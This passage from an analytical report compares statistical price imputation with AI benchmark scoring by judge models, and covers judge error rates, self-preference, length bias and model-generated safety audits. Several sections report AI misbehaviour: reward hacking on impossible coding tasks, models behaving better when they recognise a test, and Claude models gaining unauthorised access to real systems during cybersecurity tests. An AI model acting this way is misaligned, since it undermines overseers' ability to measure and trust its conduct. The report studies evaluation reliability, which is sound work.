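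The imputation shares Eurostat published covered only imputation due to the pandemic, not routine imputation. According to its *Méthodologie*, Eurostat stopped publishing them from September 2021 because imputation had become low. Its lists of flagged sub-indices end in March 2022.

### Withholding or flagging

When an office withholds a number with little data behind it, nobody can quote it. If the office publishes the number with a flag instead, the flag is easily lost when someone copies the number into a chart or an article, as the denominator of the 36% was. Losing the flag matters most for carry-forward, because without it a price that nobody checked looks the same as a price that did not change.

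Withholding a figure affects other statistics calculated from it, including later ones. Because of the October 2025 gap, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had no 12-month rate for all items a year later. It could still report that gasoline prices had risen 37.4% over the year and that prices of used cars and trucks had fallen 3.3%, because it had October 2025 values for both. BLS also had to calculate most of its 2025 annual averages from 11 months. Eurostat considered gaps like these unacceptable in an index used to guide monetary policy and adjust bonds, pensions and wages.

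Withholding a figure also leaves the imputed values in the calculation, as it did with the carried-forward prices for October 2025. BLS published November's all-items index, which still included motor vehicle insurance, but did not publish a separate insurance figure. Readers who need that figure must estimate it themselves, and BLS refers them to a factsheet on approximating missing data. Readers may arrive at different estimates and may not label them as estimates.

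A stricter threshold would withhold more indexes. From January 2020 to July 2023, a rule requiring a density of at least 50% would have removed 948 of 6,586 national monthly item indexes, or 14%. Hospital services would have lost 36 months and physicians' services 24. BLS has no plans to adopt such a rule. If it instead flagged indexes below 50%, it could still publish all of them and show readers which 948 were missing most of their planned prices.

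Flagging imputed figures is therefore the better default when they feed into other calculations, as long as the office also publishes the imputed share and the method. Withholding a figure loses less information when an item index has almost no data of its own. In August 2021, leased vehicles had an adequacy of 19% and a density of 7%, so a published figure would mostly have repeated price changes from other cells.

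## Answers graded by another model

A statistical office imputes a price when its collectors fail to get one. AI developers could usually get an expert's grade, but experts are slow and expensive, and a benchmark may need thousands of grades for every new model. Developers therefore often use a judge model to grade every answer, which makes the imputed share of the score 100%.

### From question to score

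DRACO, a test of research skills from the search company Perplexity, has 100 tasks based on real users' queries. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes how the company ran the test:

1. The model receives a task, searches the web and writes a report to a file.
2. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, receives the report and a rubric that experts wrote for the task.
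3. A fixed prompt from the original DRACO paper tells the judge how to grade.
4. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet.
5. A formula turns these verdicts into a score for the report. The judge grades each report five times, and Anthropic reports the mean.

Experts influenced the score through the rubrics, but the judge alone decided whether a report satisfied them.

According to the DRACO paper, changing the judge can move scores by 10 to 25 points while leaving the order of the systems unchanged. DRACO's developers mainly used Gemini 3 Pro, which is no longer available, so Anthropic had to use a different judge and warns readers not to compare its scores directly with the paper's. Grading each report five times doesn't remove the difference between judges, because it averages out only the random variation in one judge's verdicts.

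The score also depends on the text the judge is given. In the Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal software company Harvey, models produce documents like those a junior lawyer might draft for a partner. Anthropic had to change its grading software so that tracked changes in Word files displayed correctly. Before this fix, the judge may have graded a different text from the one a lawyer would have read.

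A second model's review can change a grade. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions across dozens of subjects. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers, and Claude Opus 5 then searched the transcripts for cases in which the tested model had found an answer on a website about the test. Anthropic counted confirmed cases as wrong. A missed case would raise the score even if Opus 4.6 had graded every answer correctly.

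### Answer keys, rubrics and preferences

Judging is easiest when the answer is known. CritPt has 71 problems in theoretical physics, each with a single answer in the form of a formula, a number or a short program. The judge only has to check whether the model's answer is equivalent to the one in the key. Text matching can't do this reliably because physicists can write the same formula in many ways. The judge's likely mistakes are rejecting an unfamiliar form of the right formula and overlooking a wrong sign, and a physicist can settle either with some algebra. Flaws in the questions may be a bigger problem. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the 71 problem statements, which reviewers had flagged as ambiguous, incomplete or mistyped.

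With a rubric, the judge has to interpret each criterion and apply it to a long piece of work, and two competent experts may disagree about the result. The effect of a wrong verdict depends on how the benchmark combines the verdicts. If the score is the average share of criteria met, one wrong verdict out of 50 changes a task's score by two points. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, a task counts as a success only if the judge passes every criterion, so one wrong verdict can change the result for the whole task. The median task has 56 criteria. Fable 5.1 met 90.81% of the criteria but succeeded on 19.09% of the tasks.

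Suppose a document meets every criterion and the judge wrongly fails 1% of satisfied criteria, independently of each other. Its chance of passing is 0.99 raised to the number of criteria, which is 79% for the shortest rubric (23 criteria), 57% for the median one and 14% for the longest (194 criteria). Real mistakes probably cluster in certain documents, which would make the effect smaller. Mistakes in the other direction matter less, since wrongly passing a criterion changes the result only if the judge also passes every other criterion the document fails. All-or-nothing scores from a judge are therefore more likely to be too low than too high when most of the work is good.

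A judge can also compare two pieces of work and choose the better one. Evaluators turn many such choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess. The gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, combines a rubric with comparisons by a panel of AI models. Anthropic reports ratings of 1694 for Fable 5.1 and 1685 for Claude Opus 5. On the usual Elo scale, a 9-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons.

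That small lead hides larger differences. Fable 5.1 met more of the rubric (61.5% against 57.2%) and was 45 points ahead on analytical quality but 77 points behind on presentation. The overall order depends on how much presentation counts and on whether the panel's taste in documents matches that of the people who would use them. Taste has no answer key, so the only available standard is what a defined group of experts would choose.

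### How judge errors change the score

Let θ be the true accuracy, the share of answers that an expert would mark correct. A judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Correct answers that the judge passes make up θ·q₁ of the total. The judge also passes a fraction 1 − q₀ of the wrong answers, which are 1 − θ of the total. The expected score is the sum:

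p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

For example, if a model with a true accuracy of 70% gives 1,000 answers, 700 are correct. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 passes 665 of the correct answers and 60 of the 300 wrong ones. The model's score is 725 out of 1,000, or 72.5%, which is 2.5 percentage points too high.

The judge passed 60 wrong answers and rejected 35 correct ones. These errors partly cancel, so its 95 mistakes raise the score by only 25 answers. An agreement rate is therefore a poor measure of the bias in a score. A judge that rejected 70 correct answers and passed 25 wrong ones would also agree with the expert on 90.5% of answers, but it would give the model a score of 65.5%.

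The formula can also be written as p = Jθ + (1 − q₀), where J is Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Here it is 0.75.

| True accuracy | Expected score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35.0% | +15.0 |
| 50% | 57.5% | +7.5 |
| 70% | 72.5% | +2.5 |
| 80% | 80.0% | 0 |
| 90% | 87.5% | −2.5 |
| 100% | 95.0% | −5.0 |

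The same judge can overstate the accuracy of weak models and understate that of strong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error changes sign at a true accuracy of (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁), which is 80% in this example. Differences between models are also multiplied by J, so a model that improves from 50% to 90% appears to gain only 30 points. Specificity matters most on a hard test that most models fail, because nearly all the answers being graded are wrong, while sensitivity matters most as models approach full marks.

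Adding questions narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct the grader's bias. With 100 answers, the usual 95% interval around 72.5% extends about 9 points either way and includes the true 70%, but with 10,000 answers it extends only 0.9 points and no longer includes it. An evaluator who has measured q₁ and q₀ on a sample that experts also graded can estimate θ from p, but published scores seldom include both numbers.

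If a judge has the same error rates for two models, it understates the gap between them but doesn't put them in the wrong order. Different error rates can reverse the order. Suppose Model A's true accuracy is 72% and Model B's is 70%, and the judge passes 95% of correct answers from either. It rejects 80% of A's wrong answers but only 70% of B's, perhaps because B's wrong answers come with more convincing explanations. A then scores 74.0% and B scores 75.5%.

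### Checking judges against known answers

This kind of reversal also happens with real models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged the answers. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with a known answer to each question, so Fiedler could measure each judge's J separately for each model's answers.

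| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers | Gemma 3's true lead, points | Lead according to the judge, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 |

Both judges put the weaker model ahead in both subjects, and all four 95% intervals for the lead excluded zero. Qwen 2.5 was nearly five points worse at biology, but a reader who saw only the judges' scores and intervals would have concluded with some confidence that it was better. On Gemma 3's biology answers, Mistral Large was not distinguishable from a judge that guesses.

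The mathematics results are more worrying in one way, because a modest error was enough to produce a clear but false winner between two models that were almost tied. This happened even though the judges were much better at grading mathematics and the difference in J between the two models was small enough to be due to chance. Many new models launch with leads of one or two points.

Leading laboratories now use much stronger models as judges, so these error rates should not be applied to them. Comparing a multiple-choice answer with a key is easy, so judges that made this many errors were probably working out for themselves whether an answer was right. The experiment is therefore a better guide to what can go wrong when the judge has no key. Fiedler also cites a benchmark on which judges' accuracy ranged from near chance to about 80%, and earlier work in which judges remained inaccurate after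 developers had improved their prompts or trained them to match human labels.

Measuring a judge's errors is harder on open-ended work, because the standard is an expert's opinion and experts disagree with one another, as METR's maintainers did. Some of a judge's apparent mistakes are therefore disagreements among experts. An evaluator can reduce this problem by having several experts grade each answer and reporting how often they agree with one another and with the judge.

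The capabilities chapter of Anthropic's card names the judge for eight benchmarks that the company graded itself. It doesn't give the judge's sensitivity, specificity or rate of agreement with experts for any of them. Readers therefore know p but not the sensitivity and specificity they would need to estimate θ.

### Judges that grade their relatives

A judge may score its own answers, or those of related models, higher because they resemble what it would have written. This concern applies to system cards, since all eight of those judges are Claude models grading other Claude models. Harvey's benchmark uses a Claude judge by default. Anthropic replaced a Gemini judge with a Claude one on DRACO and GDP.pdf, a test of reading professional documents.

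HealthBench Professional allows a rough comparison of two judges, because Anthropic and OpenAI each used a different one to grade the same Claude models. The benchmark has 525 conversations written by physicians, and the judge grades the models' replies against rubrics. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a competing model, reports OpenAI's own runs with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Both companies adjusted the scores for length.

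| Model | Raw score, Claude judge | Adjusted score, Claude judge | Adjusted score, GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.2% | 62.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.4% | 59.8% | 56.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 68.9% | 63.3% | 60.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 63.4% |

The Claude models score 2.4 to 4.0 points lower with the GPT judge, which is enough to change how close they appear to Astra. In OpenAI's runs, Astra leads Fable 5 by 2.5 points and Fable 5.1 by 5.3. Compared with the scores Anthropic published for those models, Astra's leads are 0.1 and 1.3 points.

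These figures are what one would expect if each judge favoured its own family, but Claude Opus 4.8 may grade all models more leniently, or the two companies' settings may have differed in other ways. There is no score for Astra from the Claude judge. If Astra also gained about three points under that judge, this would suggest that the judge is more lenient in general, whereas no gain would make family preference a much better explanation. Any laboratory that compares its model with a competitor's could run this check by grading both sets of answers with both judges.

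By contrast, Fiedler's data suggest little preference for related models. Gemma 4 is a newer relative of Gemma 3, so such a preference should have helped Gemma 3. Relative to Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 scored only 0.8 points better under Gemma 4 than under Mistral Large in mathematics, and 1.2 points better in biology. Both differences are small compared with the uncertainty, and Gemma 4 still ranked Gemma 3 below Qwen 2.5. But multiple-choice answers leave little room for a judge to prefer a style, so a preference for related models would be more likely to affect the grading of essays, reports and medical advice.

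AA-Briefcase uses a panel of models to grade answers, which is a partial remedy because no single model's biases decide the result. The panel helps less if its members share a bias, for example toward confident prose or heavy formatting.

### Length and wording

The HealthBench Professional scores also depend heavily on answer length. Changing the judge did not change the order of the three Claude models, but adjusting for length did. Fable 5 is last before the adjustment, with 68.9%, and first after it, with 63.3%, because it loses only 5.6 points while Fable 5.1 loses 12.1 and Opus 5 loses 13.6.

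Longer answers score well under a rubric because they have more chances to mention the points it lists. Part of that advantage is deserved. A reply that lists every relevant drug interaction may be better than one that lists half, and a doctor grading with the same rubric would also give it more points. The rest may come from a judge that gives credit for vague mentions, or from a rubric with no penalty for padding. The raw and adjusted scores are not enough to separate these causes. An evaluator would also need to have experts grade the same long and short answers as the judge, then check whether the judge's errors increase with length.

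Models can also lose points by doing too much. FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from the company Cognition, combines tests with rubric criteria, some of which a model grades. It fails any change to a file outside the task's scope, even a helpful one. When Anthropic set Fable 5.1 to think harder, the model got more of the code right but also added small extras, such as a comment in a neighbouring file, and its score fell. Asking the model to be brief reduced these extras, but Anthropic published the scores from runs without that request.

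OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a message asking it to avoid unrelated cleanup and excessive test files, and said it had not optimised the message for the benchmark. Astra scored 64.5% on the larger version of FrontierCode, compared with 63.6% for Fable 5.1. The lead is only 0.9 points, so the message could account for all of it.

Automatic checks can also penalise an answer for its form. On BenchCAD, in which models write code that draws machine parts, the original grader rejected some GPT-5.5 answers that described the right geometry but returned it as a different type of object. Anthropic fixed the grader, and BenchCAD adopted the change. Anyone with the code could find and reproduce that error. A judge model's bias against a style is harder to find, because it may appear only as a slightly lower average over many answers.

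### How many results depend on a judge

Fiedler says it is common practice to report raw judge scores without correction or confidence intervals. To quantify this for one major release, the tally below sorts the results in the capabilities chapter of Anthropic's card of 1 September 2026 by grading method. The tally is this report's own count, not Anthropic's.

Each separately named test with a score for Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 counts once. Subsets, effort levels and tool settings do not add to the count, but the two protein-design tests and the two laboratory-protocol tests count separately because their tasks differ. A test goes under "AI model" if Anthropic says a model supplied any part of the grade. It goes under "not stated" if the chapter does not explain the grading, even if the method is well known from other sources. The count excludes the card's other chapters, which cover safety,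 cybersecurity and dangerous biology.

| Grading method | Tests | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code or checking the finished work with a program | DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench-Science, ProgramBench, BenchCAD, Toolathlon, AutomationBench | 6 | 15% |
| Match to a key, or a computed measure | Chartography, ProteinGym Hard, protein sequence generation | 3 | 8% |
| Human grader | None | 0 | 0% |
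| AI model, for all or part of the grade | FrontierCode, CritPt, Humanity's Last Exam, DRACO, OSWorld 2.0, GDP.pdf, Legal Agent Benchmark, AA-Briefcase, HealthBench, HealthBench Professional | 10 | 26% |
| Not stated | SWE-bench Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal; FrontierSWE; Terminal-Bench 4.0; CursorBench; ArXivMath; OfficeQA; GDPval-AA; ARC-AGI-1 and 2; GMMLU; MILU; BioMysteryBench; SpatialBench; SingleCellBench; protein library ranking; organic chemistry; two protocol tests | 20 | 51% |

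At least 10 of the 39 tests, or 26%, depend on a judge. Anthropic explains the grading of 19 tests, and those 10 are among them. At least eight of the other 20 almost certainly need no judge: Terminal-Bench 4.0 and the three versions of SWE-bench check answers by running software tests, the two ARC-AGI tests compare grids of coloured squares, and GMMLU and MILU are multiple-choice. If the remaining 12 all used a judge, the total would be 22 tests, or 56%.

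The ten tests depend on a judge to different degrees. On CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam, the judge compares answers with a key. FrontierCode and OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, use a model for only part of the grading. The remaining six, including both health benchmarks, rely on rubrics or preferences, where judges have the most room for error. The protein-sequence test is a borderline case. It involves no judge, but its score includes a computed confidence that a protein will fold, which is an imputed substitute for making the protein in a laboratory.

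People wrote many of the questions, keys and rubrics for the tests in this chapter, but none of the test descriptions mention a human grader or any other human role in the scoring.

The same rule gives much less information about OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Its tables list 30 tests, excluding the alignment tests and two composite indexes. OpenAI identifies a model as the grader for one, HealthBench Professional, and a computed measure for another, which involves reading sheet music. It does not state the method for the other 28. This count excludes the separate *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a more natural place for such details, but many readers see the scores side by side in the announcement. Its table shows 57.2% for Astra on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, next to 65.0% for Fable 5.1. The 65.0% matches Anthropic's own figure, which a Claude judge produced, but OpenAI does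 not state in the table what graded Astra.

*Gemini 3.5 Flash*, a Google DeepMind model card from earlier in 2026, refers readers to a separate page for details of its evaluation methods. The tally has no figure for Google, and it is one release behind for Anthropic, which launched Fable 5.2 in November. If each results table had a column naming the grader, readers could make the count themselves for every new model.

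## Safety tests written, labelled and judged by models

In many of the capability tests above, people wrote the questions or the rubric and a judge graded the answers. In a safety test, a model may also write the scenario, generate the user's messages and label which response is correct. Each of these steps is an imputation, and their errors can compound.

### One audit from start to finish

Petri is an open-source tool for testing AI models for worrying behaviour. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. An audit starts from a seed instruction, which briefly describes a situation. In one example, the tested model receives private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing. An auditor model turns the seed into a full scenario, writes the user's messages and makes up the results of any tools the tested model calls.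 Judge models then score the transcript on dimensions such as deception of the user.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes the January version in enough detail to separate the parts.

| Part of the test | Who supplied it | What people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Seed instructions | Researchers | They revised the existing seeds by hand and added 70, for a total of 181 |
| Scenario, user and tool results | Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.1 | They read some transcripts, and a classifier checked each turn for realism |
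| Reply | The model under test | – |
| Score | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 | Anthropic reports no comparison with human scores |

Only the reply is a direct record of what the tested model did, and it answers a situation that another model made up.

Each tested model went through every seed once with each auditor, which gave 362 transcripts per model. Three judges scored each transcript, for a total of 1,086 scores. Each seed accounts for six of these scores, so they are not all independent. If the six always matched, an interval that treated them as independent would be too narrow by a factor of about 2.4.

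Anthropic advises readers to compare Petri scores between models and not to read much into their absolute level, which depends on how many seeds happen to invite the behaviour. These comparisons can also be imperfect, because the Petri auditor improvises from each seed and may put two models in different scenarios.

Changes to the scenarios can also affect the scores. Many models can recognise a test and may behave better when they do, so Anthropic rewrote seeds and had the classifier send implausible messages back to the auditor. Together, these measures cut the rate at which Claude models recognised the test by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, which would have looked like better behaviour if researchers had not read the transcripts. The researchers concluded that the scores had probably fallen because the opportunities to misbehave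 had become less obvious and some models had missed them.

The third version of Petri has an add-on called Dish, which can test a model with the system prompt and surrounding software it has in real use, so the auditor has to invent less of the test. Anthropic has also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that Petri is independent of any AI laboratory.

### The effect of the auditor

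Petri explores many behaviours, while its companion tool Bloom measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages, in which a model works out what the behaviour involves, writes scenarios, plays the user and the tools, and scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

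Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared 11 possible judges with those labels. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. A rank correlation measures only whether the judge put the transcripts in the same order as people did. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high would keep the order but move every 5 and 6 over the threshold. The team also compared low, middle and high scores and found the best agreement at the two ends, which is more reassuring. But the 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, so there were only three or four for each.

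In another check, the researchers gave ten models hidden instructions to behave oddly. Bloom distinguished nine of them from the same models without the instructions. In the tenth case, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. This shows that Bloom can find frequent behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that Bloom can find rare behaviour. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they generally don't know the true rate of any behaviour in the models they test.

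The results also depend on which model plays the user. One model was altered to take on a steadily more peppy tone. With most user models, its average score was about six points above the ordinary model's, but with GPT-5 as the user, the gap was one point.

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested how much Petri's results depend on the material the auditor can consult. They ran 20 audits for most combinations of auditor, tested model and material. One behaviour they scored was reward hacking, which here means using an unintended workaround to pass an impossible coding task. When auditors could consult records of the tested model's past performance on a related benchmark, the average score rose for all four pairs of models, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a scale of 1 to 10. Giving auditors only the benchmark's abstract produced most of the rise. When auditors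 could consult an outside codebase instead, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another.

The tested models were the same throughout, so these differences came from the auditor. Both 1.7 and 6.1 are correct records of what happened. A developer looking for the worst a model might do would prefer the auditor that got 6.1, but neither number estimates how often the model cheats in ordinary use. The auditor had no consistent effect on the other two behaviours, harmful compliance and sycophancy.

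### Synthetic labels and answer keys

A synthetic label is a category that a model assigns to an item, such as "harmful" for a request, and that later steps treat as true. A synthetic answer key is a set of correct answers written by a model. In a refusal test, the label serves as the answer key because the correct response to a harmful request is to refuse it.

Suppose a model labels 500 requests as harmful, but 50 of them are harmless, such as a nurse's question about a dangerous dose. A tested model that refuses only the 450 harmful requests scores 90%, while one that refuses all 500 scores 100%. The wrong labels therefore give the less useful model a higher score, even if every refusal and answer is recorded correctly.

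Synthetic labels can also enter a test before scoring. Slater and colleagues gave their auditors past records sorted by whether the tested model had shown the behaviour. For reward hacking and sycophancy, a judge model helped sort them. The auditors used those labels to plan their scenarios, and other judges scored the results.

*UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, compares model labels with human ones and finds reasonably high consistency that varies by model. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable replies, while another judge did the opposite. Fanar's ratio of misses to false alarms was between 14 and 20 to one without examples in the prompt, and about five to one with them. Changing the judge, or adding examples to its prompt, can therefore change whether a violation rate is too low or too high.

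### When the behaviour is rare

Judge errors matter most when the behaviour is rare, as serious misbehaviour usually is. A safety judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful replies it correctly labels harmful, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies it correctly labels harmless. The table shows the results of the general formula for judge error for 10,000 replies, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97.

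| | True rate 1% | True rate 0.5% | True rate 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, flagged | 90 | 45 | 0 |
| Harmful replies, missed | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Harmless replies, flagged | 297 | 299 | 300 |
| Reported rate | 3.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Share of flags that are right | 23% | 13% | 0% |

At a true rate of 1%, the reported rate is 3.9%, almost four times the true rate, and most flags are false. Halving the harmful behaviour lowers the reported rate by only about a ninth, to 3.4%. Even with 10,000 replies from each model, that difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. If an expert had read every reply, the difference between 1% and 0.5% would be about four standard errors.

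A small drop in specificity can hide the improvement. If the safer model's replies are slightly harder to judge, so that specificity falls from 0.97 to 0.96, its reported rate is 4.4%, and it looks worse than the model that misbehaves twice as often.

Developers report some behaviours at much lower rates. Anthropic reports in its card for Mythos 5.1 that its monitoring of internal use caught the model working around certain restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. For the rate to be that low, either the monitor raised false alarms on fewer than one in 10,000 harmless completions or a later step removed the false alarms. Either way, the figure leaves out any cases the monitor missed.

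### Tests of safety judges

Two studies published enough counts to calculate a judge's error rates. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a safety method for models that take audio, had people check 500 of its judge's verdicts. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) examines whether a memory of past tasks makes AI agents less safe. A human annotator checked 855 pairs of replies that Claude Sonnet 3.5 had judged. Each pair had one reply produced with the memory and one without. The last column of the table assumes that the same error rates would apply to a model whose true rate of harmful replies is 1%.

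| Replies | Harmful, human | Harmful, judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rate if the true rate were 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARSteer | 37.2% | 45.2% | 0.98 | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Remembering More, without memory | 9.7% | 13.3% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.4% |
| Remembering More, with memory | 20.7% | 33.6% | 0.99 | 0.83 | 17.3% |

Both judges missed very few harmful responses but raised many false alarms. In all 43 false alarms in *SARSteer*, the model refused and then explained why the request was dangerous or suggested something legitimate, but the judge flagged the response because of its topic.

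The memory study shows how uneven errors distort a comparison. Memory raised the harmful rate by 11 percentage points according to the annotator and by 20 according to the judge, because the judge made many more false alarms on replies that used the memory. Of the judge's 161 flags for violations attributed specifically to memory, 81 were correct and 80 were false, and it missed no violations of this kind. *Remembering More, Risking More* treats its reported rate as an upper bound, which is fair for these replies, but the size of memory's effect needs the same caution.

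*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is a larger audit, covering 6,642 replies that models gave under adversarial testing and that an automatic judge had flagged. By the study's counts, people rated 1,437 of them (22%) harmful, close to the 23% in the example above. Four other safety classifiers, all from 2024, did little better than chance on a balanced selection of the same replies. Their accuracy on all replies was probably much higher, because the first judge had already removed the easy ones, those that looked plainly safe. The audit also can't measure how many harmful replies the first judge missed, because it includes only flagged replies.

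Some safety studies use panels of judges, whose members can disagree widely. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) takes the majority vote of three fairly small models, which were unanimous on only about 22% of some 280,000 replies. Three judges choosing at random between two labels would be unanimous 25% of the time, although some of the study's labels may have had more than two options. Slater and colleagues used a panel of larger models, which agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 to 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

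Agreement also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A single safety score averages over both kinds of harm.

The best results come from newer judges. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models help with research misconduct, had three people label 1,000 replies. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human majority on 90.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5%. But the two judges agreed on 96.3% of the full set of replies. If they agreed as often on the 1,000 that people labelled, both disagreed with the human majority on at least 7% of them. Averaging the two judges would leave most of their errors in place.

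*Chain of Risk* (2026) makes the strongest case for using models as judges. On 80 examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with three people slightly better than the people agreed with one another. For final replies, the correlation was 0.82 between judges and people and 0.78 between people. This agreement supports using these judges to compare models that differ a lot, but 80 examples are too few to establish the specificity needed to measure rare behaviour. Even if all 80 had been harmless and a judge had passed every one, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7%, above the 3% in the worked example.

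Some verdicts are missing. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no usable verdict on 979 of the 21,600 replies (4.5%) in *SciIntBench*. Slater and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 5 as their judge because it often refused to grade replies. In *UDHRBench*, one judge's safety filter blocked harmful replies more often than acceptable ones, so a verdict can be missing because the reply is harmful. If 1% of 21,600 replies were harmful, all 216 could be among the 979 that the judge did not grade. An evaluator who dropped ungraded replies would then report a harmful-reply rate of zero.

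### Reading every flagged case

Developers can answer much of this criticism by having people read what the judge flags. Anthropic designed Petri so that judges pass the most concerning transcripts to human reviewers. In the worked example, reviewers would read 387 replies instead of 10,000, discard the 297 false alarms and confirm 90 cases. The reported rate would be 0.9%, close to the true 1%. If the true rate halved, the confirmed rate would halve too, so human review makes the comparison valid as long as the judge's sensitivity stays the same.

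Reviewers never see the ten harmful replies that the judge marked as safe. If the judge's sensitivity were 0.45 instead of 0.90, they would confirm 45 cases and report 0.45%, the same rate as for a model that misbehaves half as often but is judged with a sensitivity of 0.90. Sensitivity could easily fall like this if a new model's misconduct is subtler than the old one's.

To find the harmful replies that the judge missed, somebody has to read replies it did not flag. The example has 9,613 of these, and only ten are harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 has a one-in-three chance of containing no harmful replies. A sample of about 2,500 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Sampling more heavily from the replies that scored just below the threshold would reduce the reading needed, provided that the missed replies scored close to it.

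In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the automated search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access. The company came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, which a more careful review of the first scan's flags would not have found.

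Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. The breadth of the search is reassuring, but finding all four known incidents is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47%.

### Safety results in system cards

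The count below measures how much the summary and section headings of Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 show about who made the scenarios and who judged the replies. Each heading in the chapters on safeguards, agentic safety and alignment counts once if it names a test or a review of transcripts. The entry for the automated audit also draws on *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's method.

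| Scenarios | Judge | Results | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people, acted out by a model | A model | Automated behavioural audit | 1 | 3% |
| Simulated | Not stated | Influence campaigns | 1 | 3% |
| Records of real use or training | Not stated | Monitoring of internal use; three reviews of training data | 4 | 13% |
| Not stated | Not stated | Nine tests of harmful requests, wellbeing and bias; six of malicious use and prompt injection; ten of honesty, evasion and related abilities | 25 | 81% |

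The 81% figure describes the summary and headings, not Anthropic's testing. Even so, the summary names no judge for results such as the finding that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to harmful requests "somewhat more often" than recent models. The summary of the Claude Opus 5.5 card, published three weeks later, also names no judge for its results on harmful requests.

The share judged by a model depends heavily on what counts as one result. The audit is one of 31 tests, but according to *Automated Behavioral Audit* it produces scores on roughly 30 dimensions, from 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. If each dimension counted as a result, the audit would supply about half of all results.

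OpenAI revised its card for GPT-6 Astra six days after publication, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2 also includes judged results on evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), explains that an investigator examines the model's internal activity during each audit and a judge scores the findings. The judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Both figures are imputed. The post's main complaint is that the card offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. If it made the model behave better, the audit would make Mythos 5.2 look too safe even if the judges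 had scored every transcript correctly.

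## Missing benchmark results predicted from other results

In the tests above, the tested model always produced an answer, even when another model graded it. Often, though, nobody has run the model on the benchmark. An analyst who wants a complete comparison can predict the missing result from other results, much as BLS uses prices from a different cell when it has none for bread in Philadelphia.

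### A mostly empty grid

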